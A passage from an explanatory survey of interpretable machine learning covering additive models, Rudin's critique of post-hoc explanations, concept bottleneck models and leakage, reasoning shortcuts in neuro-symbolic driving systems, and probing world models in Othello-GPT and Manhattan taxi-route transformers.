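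This problem is called concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, showed that it can severely damage the interpretability of additive models. They proposed penalizing correlations between the variables' contributions during training, which reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy. Terms for pairs of variables create a similar ambiguity. As *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) notes, part of a variable's effect can move between its own curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction, unless the developers set a rule for dividing it.

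Even an unambiguous curve may not describe a cause. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps at about age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might have changed patients' activity or health insurance, but could not rule out chance or the influence of other variables. They warned that adding or removing a variable and retraining the model would change some of the remaining curves. The curve therefore reliably shows how the model uses age, but it is much weaker evidence of the effect of age on patients.

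### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

Many developers use an unreadable model and then train a simpler one to imitate it and serve as its explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes this for decisions with serious consequences. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that developers should instead use models that people can read.

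Rudin's main objection is that the added explanations are unfaithful. If the imitation matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so it must differ somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original on 90 percent of cases gives the wrong account in the other 10 percent. Even if the two always agree, they may use different information. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not.

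Rudin goes too far when she writes that such explanations must be wrong. An explanation can leave things out and still be true, as Wallis and Shortliffe's short account of kidney stones does. Her objection holds for imitations of a model, because nothing ensures that an imitation reaches its outputs the way the original does.

She also calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate, at least if the data consist of meaningful variables. A program called CORELS learned this rule list from records in Broward County, Florida:

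1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is very hard in the worst case, but CORELS found the best list for these data in under a minute.

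The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get each of 130 entries wrong 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see from the list that it leaves out how serious the current crime is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that. Readers can also object to specific rules, such as the first, which applies only to men.

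COMPAS is a poor test of whether complex models are more accurate, though. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if the company published it. The list therefore shows only that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy. Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid is better evidence. The methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions by much more than that.

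Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and text. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. The pneumonia model did not have this problem because its variables included findings, such as a collapsed lung, that someone had already read from the X-ray. Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought large gains with images, but thinks developers can build some readable structure into these networks. One attempt uses networks that predict named concepts before making their final prediction.

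She proposed banning unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate readable alternatives are, which would at least make companies try them.

### Rules written by a language model

Language models can now write readable rules from data. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a language model statistical summaries of patient records and ask it for relevant medical knowledge, such as sensible thresholds. The language model then writes a classifier as an ordinary computer program, with conditions like "age at least 65 and systolic blood pressure below 90". It uses the program's errors to revise it in small steps, and the system keeps the valid versions. If hospitals start recording new variables, the language model revises the old rules instead of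 starting again.

On several medical datasets, these programs predicted about as well as leading methods. They did best when the data covered few patients or the outcomes were very rare. Each finished program consists of explicit rules, so readers don't have to understand the language model that wrote them.

The asthma case suggests a limit to this approach, because feedback from the pneumonia records would have favoured the asthma rule, which made predictions for asthma patients more accurate. The language model's medical knowledge might have counted against the rule, but someone would then have had to decide whether to trust it or the records. The rules also have the defect that Clancey found in MYCIN's, since a threshold in a program doesn't include the reason for choosing it.

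### Do readers catch the mistakes?

The developers of the pneumonia model found the asthma rule when they examined the model before using it. Their situation differs from that of a doctor or judge who uses a model on one case after another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how ordinary people use readable models. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

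In the first experiment, each participant saw a model with two or eight variables, presented either with its weights visible or as a black box. The two-variable model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments and, except for one unusual apartment, the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-variable black box did, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because of the bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not.

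The second experiment used prices typical of the whole United States and had the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms also removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggested that software should warn users about unusual cases, and perhaps hide a model's internals until someone asks for them.

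The participants were not experts, and all four experiments used simple models of apartment prices, so doctors might do better with a medical model. The researchers found it easy to design the misleading apartment because they could read the model's weights. Reading the weights helped them find a weakness in advance, but it did not help the participants notice it in a particular case.

### What the Austrian customer could be told

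The Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract never had a chance to examine the model. Dun & Bradstreet told her it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain the score, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. She went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what she needed to know.

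The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. For an additive model, that would amount to the curves and her position on each. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the explanation.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex the calculation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must also explain why the assessment used against the customer differed from the favourable score it had sent her.

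Rudin had complained that European law required an explanation without making clear whether it had to be faithful. The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful one for automated decisions like this one. The judgment doesn't require a readable model, but a company that can't work out how its model reached a decision will find it hard to comply. An explanation short enough for the customer to follow may also contain too little for her to check it.

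An additive model makes it easy to follow the court's suggestion and tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. The feverish 86-year-old's risk, for example, would be 14 percent instead of 30 without the contribution from fever. This describes the model and doesn't mean that bringing the fever down would save the patient. Rudin also objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person. But according to the court, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest a decision. If the customer's address had made the difference, she might not be able to change it, but she could argue that it was irrelevant to whether she would pay €10 a month.

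## Bird and traffic classifiers: networks made to reason through named concepts

Additive models like the one for pneumonia don't suit photographs, because a curve for a single pixel would mean nothing to a reader. One solution is to train a neural network to turn the pixels into named properties, then classify the photograph from those properties alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. Their model has two stages. The first stage, g, takes an image x and computes a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings". The second stage, f, receives only these scores and predicts the answer:

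ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

To build a concept bottleneck model, developers take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match labels that people have supplied. People choose what each unit should stand for before training starts, whereas Hinton had to study his network's weights to find out that one unit tracked generations.

### Correcting a sparrow

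Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used a version small enough to follow by hand. It distinguishes Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow by six concepts: a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest, plain sides, a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest.

Suppose a photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, but the first stage misses the stripes on its chest. The second stage is a logistic regression, so it adds up weighted concepts. Say that the other five concepts bring the total to −0.2, that a striped chest is worth 1.5 points, and that a positive total means Savannah (the numbers are invented). The probability of a Savannah sparrow is then

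1 / (1 + exp(0.2)) ≈ 0.45

and the model wrongly answers Le Conte's. A person who notices the stripes can switch that concept on. The total rises to 1.3, the probability to 0.79, and the answer changes to Savannah. This person needs to recognize stripes but doesn't need to know what either species looks like.

Koh and colleagues' bird model was much larger, with 112 concepts and 200 species. It identified 80.1 percent of the test birds correctly, compared with 82.5 percent for an ordinary network. It also got about 97 percent of the concepts right, but answering "no" every time would score about 90 percent, because a typical concept applies to only about one bird in ten.

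*Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (2023) reports that a later rerun of this model was 80.0 percent accurate without corrections and 89.4 percent accurate with them. The corrections in these experiments came from the dataset's labels, not from people looking at the pictures. Koh and colleagues had assigned those labels by species. If most crows in the data had black wings, for example, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A correction therefore gave the model the typical features of the right species, which a person could not always see in one photograph. Koh and colleagues corrected only the visible parts of a bird, but still called their results optimistic.

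The bottleneck also reduced errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, always using the same kind for each species in training, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63 percent of the test birds wrong, and the bottleneck model 48 percent. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the first stage was trained to recognize it against many backgrounds.

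### With people making the corrections

Bogani and colleagues tested whether people benefit from such models. Each of their 705 participants classified ten sparrows or ten emails. The email model looks for concepts in the text, such as time pressure or a request to reply, and uses them to decide whether the email is fraudulent. On their full test sets, the sparrow model was right 81.4 percent of the time and the email model 92.3 percent, but in the experiments, everyone who had a model's help saw eight correct predictions and two wrong ones.

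| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did better than people without help, but overall not significantly better than people who saw only the answer. They did only slightly better than the 80 percent they would have scored by accepting every answer. The concepts were most useful when the email model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer.

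About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy to 86 percent, a barely significant improvement over the group that saw only answers (p = 0.049). People who chose to edit may have been more careful, though Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding non-editors made no such difference with emails. Participants tended to edit the right concepts. With sparrows, they changed 33 percent of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5 percent of those it had got right.

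### Scores that carry too much

The bottleneck only works as intended if a concept's score contains nothing except that concept. Leakage is a failure of this condition. Researchers express it with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the correct answer, there is leakage when

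I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

so that the score reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does. This is possible because a score can be any number, such as 0.62 or 0.71, and small differences between scores can carry information that a plain yes or no could not.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed it with a simple test. Koh and colleagues had also graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with only one of the ten. For one concept, predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.80. A bottleneck model with a single unit for that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 of a model with all ten concepts. The unit evidently contained far more information about the knee than the value of that one concept.

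That model had learned both stages together, so the pressure to grade the X-rays correctly also shaped the concept scores. When Margeloiu and colleagues trained the first stage on the concept alone, the error rose to 0.75 or more. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that separate training does not always prevent leakage. They used handwritten digits, with the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" and the task of telling odd digits from even ones. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", which is useless for the task. The second stage still got 69 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, because the first stage's scores varied with the shape of the digit and the second stage had learned to use that variation.

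In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had units for only two of the facts. Those two settle the answer when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the third fact decides it. A model using only the true values of the two facts could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. This model reached 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third fact.

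Leakage can undermine both uses of the concepts. A doctor might see that a model relies heavily on its score for "increased tremor" and conclude that tremor is strongly linked to the disease in the data, when the model was relying on other information in the score. Corrections can also make predictions less accurate, because replacing a score with the true value erases that other information. Koh and colleagues trained one of their X-ray models with little weight on getting the concepts right, and it became slightly less accurate when they replaced its scores with the true values.

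### Removing leakage, or keeping some of it

The most direct remedy for leakage is to train the concepts separately and round each score to yes or no before passing it to the second stage. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), such a model has no leakage by definition. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on data whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer, and accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the level expected without leakage.

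Even so, rounding doesn't guarantee that a network uses the concepts as named. Eight yes-or-no units have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code whatever the units are called. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that a bottleneck with enough random concepts can preserve a network's ability to separate the classes. It proposes splitting the decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with only a few concepts, so that random concepts are no longer enough. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons with the concepts on its list.

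Developers can also penalize leakage during training. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a penalty reduced a measure of leakage by 30 percent, from 0.208 to 0.145, and the concepts became more accurate. But low measured leakage does not always mean that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model, and one had almost no measured leakage because it predicted the answer from the image instead.

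*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6 percent of birds, while a model with 500 extra units that had no assigned meaning identified 73.3 percent. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second model to give the right answer even after every named concept had been set to its true value. This helped keep the named concepts separate from the extra information, so corrections still worked.

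This is a convincing case for someone who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them, but it is weaker as a defence of the explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that with an incomplete list of concepts, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But such a model computes its predictions entirely from the named concepts, so the concepts explain them, including the wrong ones. In the model with 500 extra units, the choice between two species may depend on units that nobody can name. The five largest weights for each species were nearly the same in both models, but hundreds of small weights can add up, as they did in the model that predicted which patients would return to hospital.

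### A pedestrian called "red light"

Concept bottleneck models need labels for every concept, and these labels are expensive. Neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, are often designed to work without them. In a common design, a network turns the input into concepts, and a logical reasoner applies human-written rules to those concepts. Developers train the system only on the final answers, so the network has to learn concepts from which the rules produce those answers.

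Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain what can go wrong with the example of a self-driving car. The car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go:

stop ⇔ red light ∨ pedestrian

The sign ∨ means "or". Suppose that for one image from the car's camera, the network gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the reasoner gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. Training then adjusts the network to make the correct action more probable.

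This design has a real advantage, since the car's action always follows from the rules and the concepts. But nothing in the training forces the network to attach the right name to each concept. It might swap them:

| On the road | Concepts the network switches on | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go |
| Red light | "pedestrian" | stop |
| Pedestrian | "red light" | stop |
| Both | both | stop |

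Because every action is correct, training does not correct the concepts behind it. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the system gets the right answers from the wrong concepts. If a passenger asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, it will cite a red light. This explanation is faithful in one sense, because the concept named "red light" did produce the decision, but it is wrong about what was on the road.

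The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose someone installs the same network in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the network activates its "red light" concept. The reasoner correctly applies the new rule, and the ambulance keeps going. A formal proof that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians would not have prevented this, because the proof would be about the network's concept of a pedestrian rather than actual pedestrians.

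*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) lists this confusion among the common shortcuts for BDD-OIA, a set of images from real driving, and includes a simulated ambulance test. Marconato and colleagues cite shortcuts in many other benchmark tasks, but think it is hard to estimate how often they occur in real applications.

### When more data settles the meaning

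More images of the same kind would not rule out the car's shortcuts, because the table already covers every combination of red lights and pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts that remain. When there is no red light and no pedestrian, the network must switch on neither concept, or the car would stop for no reason. In each of the other three situations, it can switch on either concept or both, and the car will still stop. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning concepts that always produce the right action. One of these is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

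In other tasks, more data is enough. Suppose a network learns to read pictures of single digits but is given only the sum of each pair. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6 and still get 9. Adding the example 4 + 4 = 8 rules this out. The network reads both 4s the same way, so it has to read each as a 4, and then it has to read the 5 as a 5.

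Marconato and colleagues show that, under a general condition, a system that fits its training data perfectly must have learned the right concepts. The condition is that no wrong assignment of concepts gives the right answer in every situation in the data. The theorem also assumes that data is unlimited, that the input determines the concepts, and that the concepts determine the answer. It applies only to reasoners that can't reach full certainty by mixing concepts that lead to different answers.

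For the car, adding a second task helps more than adding images. If the training also includes the ambulance's correct actions in emergencies, the network has to distinguish a red light alone from a pedestrian. Counted the same way, only three shortcuts remain, all concerning whether the network reports a red light when a pedestrian is also there. Labeling only pedestrians would leave the same three, while labeling both concepts in all four situations would leave none.

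Developers can also restrict the network itself. In one example, the system must decide whether two binary digits differ. Even when the data include all four combinations, there are 15 shortcuts. If the same component has to read each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Developers can also train the system to be uncertain between "red light" and "pedestrian" when the data don't distinguish them, which makes the ambiguity visible without removing it.

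Large pretrained models may reduce the need for labels. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested models that process images and text on a simulated version of the driving task. Training them directly on the actions did not reliably teach them the rules, but it can help them recognize concepts in unfamiliar conditions. A neuro-symbolic system could use that ability.

### What the names guarantee

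In both failures, people chose the names, but training determined what the units responded to. A leaky unit called "bone spur" may track bone spurs and much else, while a unit called "red light" may respond to pedestrians. Correct answers don't rule out either problem. High concept accuracy is evidence against a swap, but not against leakage. Interventions, such as correcting a concept or changing a rule, are a better test.

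Even human labels can differ from what their names suggest. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) points out that the people who labelled BDD-OIA marked a pedestrian as present only if the pedestrian was the reason the car stopped. Two images show people crossing the street, but one has no pedestrian label because the car was stopping for a red light. A network could match these labels perfectly and still miss a pedestrian in front of an ambulance at a red light. Similarly, a bird photographed from behind may have the label "striped breast" because its species has one.

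Symbols defined by people can have this problem too. In SNOMED CT, "amputation of hand" included the loss of a finger. But anyone could find that mistake by reading the definition, and learned concepts don't have definitions.

This matters for proposals to use symbols as a common language between people and machines. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) makes one such proposal, which includes semi-autonomous driving. Some driving models already write out their reasoning. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), a model's output lists a red light 11.6 metres ahead, compares this with the 12.9 metres it needs, and gives the decision to slow down, summarised as "Responding to red traffic light." A reader can easily check the arithmetic from the text but has to look at the road to find out whether there is a red light.

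## Othello-GPT: whether a network trained on moves represents the board

Developers give a concept bottleneck model a unit for each concept, but most networks have no such units. To explain a network's answer by what it "believes" about the world, researchers first have to find out whether its activations represent that world. They call such a representation a world model. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define it as an internal representation that can be used to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. If the data are lists of moves in a board game, the hidden state is the position on the board.

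### Learning from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc to trap opposing discs in a straight line between it and another of their own. The trapped discs then change colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal.

At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, this traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6. A player has to know the colour of each disc to work out which moves are legal, but a list of moves doesn't state the colours.

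*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves. It is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with eight layers and 512 activations per move in each layer. It received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, so the input did not show which squares are neighbours or that there is a board. It was trained only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves.

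In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent. Memorization therefore can't explain the result, but the network could still have been using rules of thumb about moves without representing a board.

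### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the 512 activations in one layer after a given move. They got the correct labels by replaying the moves. They trained the probes on 80 percent of the examples and counted mistakes on the rest, without changing Othello-GPT.

A linear probe scores each of the three answers with a different weighted sum of the activations and chooses the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with two layers. The table shows the lowest error rate each type of probe reached in any layer of the model being probed.

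| Probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison with an untrained network is important because a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, even if the network had not. The nonlinear probe could not recover the board from the untrained network, so its success with Othello-GPT must depend on something the network had learned.

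Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a control task, the labels are random, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence if the probe does just as well on a control task. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe for the colours of objects had the right answer among its top ten predictions 88 percent of the time in one language model, but it scored 96 percent on the control task. A probe for capital cities in another model scored only 40 percent on the real task and 13 percent on the control. Despite its lower accuracy, the capital-city probe is better evidence that a model represents the information being probed.

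### Changing one square

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used it by editing the activations to represent a different board and checking whether the model's predictions changed to match.

After Black opens with C5, White can legally play C4, C6 or E6. Researchers could then edit the network's activations so that they represent D5 as white again. On that edited board, C6 would be illegal because it would no longer trap a black disc, while B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. If the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, its predictions should change to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5.

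Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour. In one example, the next layer restored the old colour, so they repeated the change in each later layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that layers build up a world model gradually and use it as they go. Controlling the world model may require changes to several layers, even if one may be enough to read it.

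To score each test, the researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the changed board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, the changed board was impossible to reach by legal play, like the one with D5 above, and the average was 0.06 errors. These cases are stronger evidence because the network can't have encountered such boards in training.

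The method can also explain individual predictions. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. The squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal. An explanation such as "it predicted C6 because D5 is black" can therefore be tested on the network, whereas Hinton's interpretation of his generation unit was untested.

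### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes had done badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found a linear representation. They used probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

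A little algebra explains the difference. Let s be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = s × t

A linear probe can add s and t with any weights, but it can't multiply them. If the activations contain s and t separately, the probe can identify empty squares but will get the colour of occupied squares right only about half the time. About 53 percent of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, so its overall accuracy would be about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 percent, which is close to the 75 percent that Nanda and colleagues measured.

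The network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, which suits the game because the rules are the same for both players. A disc that stays black therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" on every turn, though a person watching would see no change. Nanda and colleagues warned that researchers can project their preconceptions onto a network, in this case by expecting it to represent discs as black or white.

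Labelling squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" also made intervening simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for the chosen label to the activations in each layer. The network made an average of 0.10 errors after they changed a disc's owner, compared with 2.72 without the change, and 0.02 after they erased a disc.

This supports the argument by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim that human concepts may be the wrong ones for describing a network, though here the right concepts already had ordinary English names. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on normal Othello and on a version with scrambled symbols for the squares. The directions for the two boards had an average similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. Aligning them with a rotation in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. Someone who had compared the directions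 without rotating them would have concluded that the network kept two unrelated boards, and describing the boards in different words would not have corrected the mistake.

The basic result has held up in other networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found similar results with four layers as with the full eight. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and used a method that needs no labelled examples to recover the board layout from all of them, with up to 99 percent accuracy.

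### A readable board that the network may not use

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account of the network, in which it updates the board and then uses the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found this account incomplete, because in the second half of a game the network often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggested that simpler clues may be enough late in the game, when a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves.

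Interventions still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them, so the network was still using the board. It probably combines several methods, so an explanation of a late move that cites only the board may be incomplete.

In chess, the link between the probe and the moves can be much weaker. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess-playing networks with sequences of legal moves chosen to make them predict an illegal one. Choosing sequences to mislead the probe was not an effective way to cause illegal predictions, and training the network and the probe together hardly made the network's moves more reliable. When the network did predict an illegal move, the probe's board was often more accurate than the prediction. An explanation of the move based on that board would therefore describe a position the network had apparently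 not relied on.

### Taxi routes and an impossible map of Manhattan

A network can make very good predictions without representing the world correctly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

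Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers on lists of directions, such as "north" or "southwest", that lead from a starting point to a destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. Nearly 100 percent of the networks' predicted turns were legal, and linear probes could read the taxi's current intersection with 91 to 99 percent accuracy.

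Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns are possible from there. The test takes continuations that the network generates after one route and checks whether it also accepts them after the other. The network trained on random walks passed in 50 percent of cases, and the one trained on shortest routes passed in 10 percent. The researchers also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

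Detours exposed the problem in practice. The shortest-route network normally produced valid routes 99 percent of the time. This fell to 69 percent when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with random legal ones, and to below 10 percent when they replaced 10 percent. The random-walk network was much more robust, producing valid routes 74 percent of the time even with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

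Othello-GPT passed the equivalent test for 98 percent of positions. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games scored 0, although a nonlinear probe could read the board from it with an error rate of 9.4 percent. Being able to read the board from one network therefore does not guarantee that a similar network will treat identical positions alike.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the inside of the random-walk taxi network and reaches a different conclusion about its map. The researchers found a direction in the network's activations for nearly every intersection. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, changing the represented position to one next to the destination led the network's next move to reach the destination in at least one test. They also activated an intersection, gave the network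 a turn, and checked which intersections became more active. The correct intersection ranked first for 77 percent of streets and in the top five for 93 percent.

The network failed mostly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. Each direction is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. At that angle, a signal of strength 1 for the correct intersection also registers as cos 48° ≈ 0.67 for the neighbour, which leaves a gap of 0.33. Halving the signal shrinks the gap to 0.17, so a smaller disturbance can make the wrong intersection the most active one. The signal was especially weak on long rides that were still far from the destination, which almost never occurred in training.

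Interventions support this diagnosis. In the four main kinds of failure, removing the interfering position signals cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 percent. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from Vafa and colleagues' test. The activations gave the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

If they are right, "it believes there is a street here" would often be a false explanation of an illegal turn, because the network represents the streets well enough but has confused one intersection with another. The map also doesn't explain which legal turn the network chooses. The network uses a separate representation of the direction to the destination for that. When the researchers removed that representation, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

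This is a good defence of the random-walk network's map, but that network had already done best on Vafa and colleagues' tests. The finding doesn't show that the shortest-route network, which one detour in a hundred turns could badly disrupt, has an equally good map. Changes to training may help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), a network trained on shortest routes did better on both the same-intersection test and detours when it was trained to predict several turns at once.

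Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, which makes many confusions between intersections harmless. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, had found something similar in Othello. When they retrained networks to output the whole board, the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. Training on legal moves rewards a network for distinguishing positions only as far as predicting those moves requires.

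### Orbits with and without gravity

The 2025 study's best-known experiment concerned planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted the next position almost perfectly. They then retrained it on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, this depends on the two masses and the distance r between the planet and its sun:

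F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

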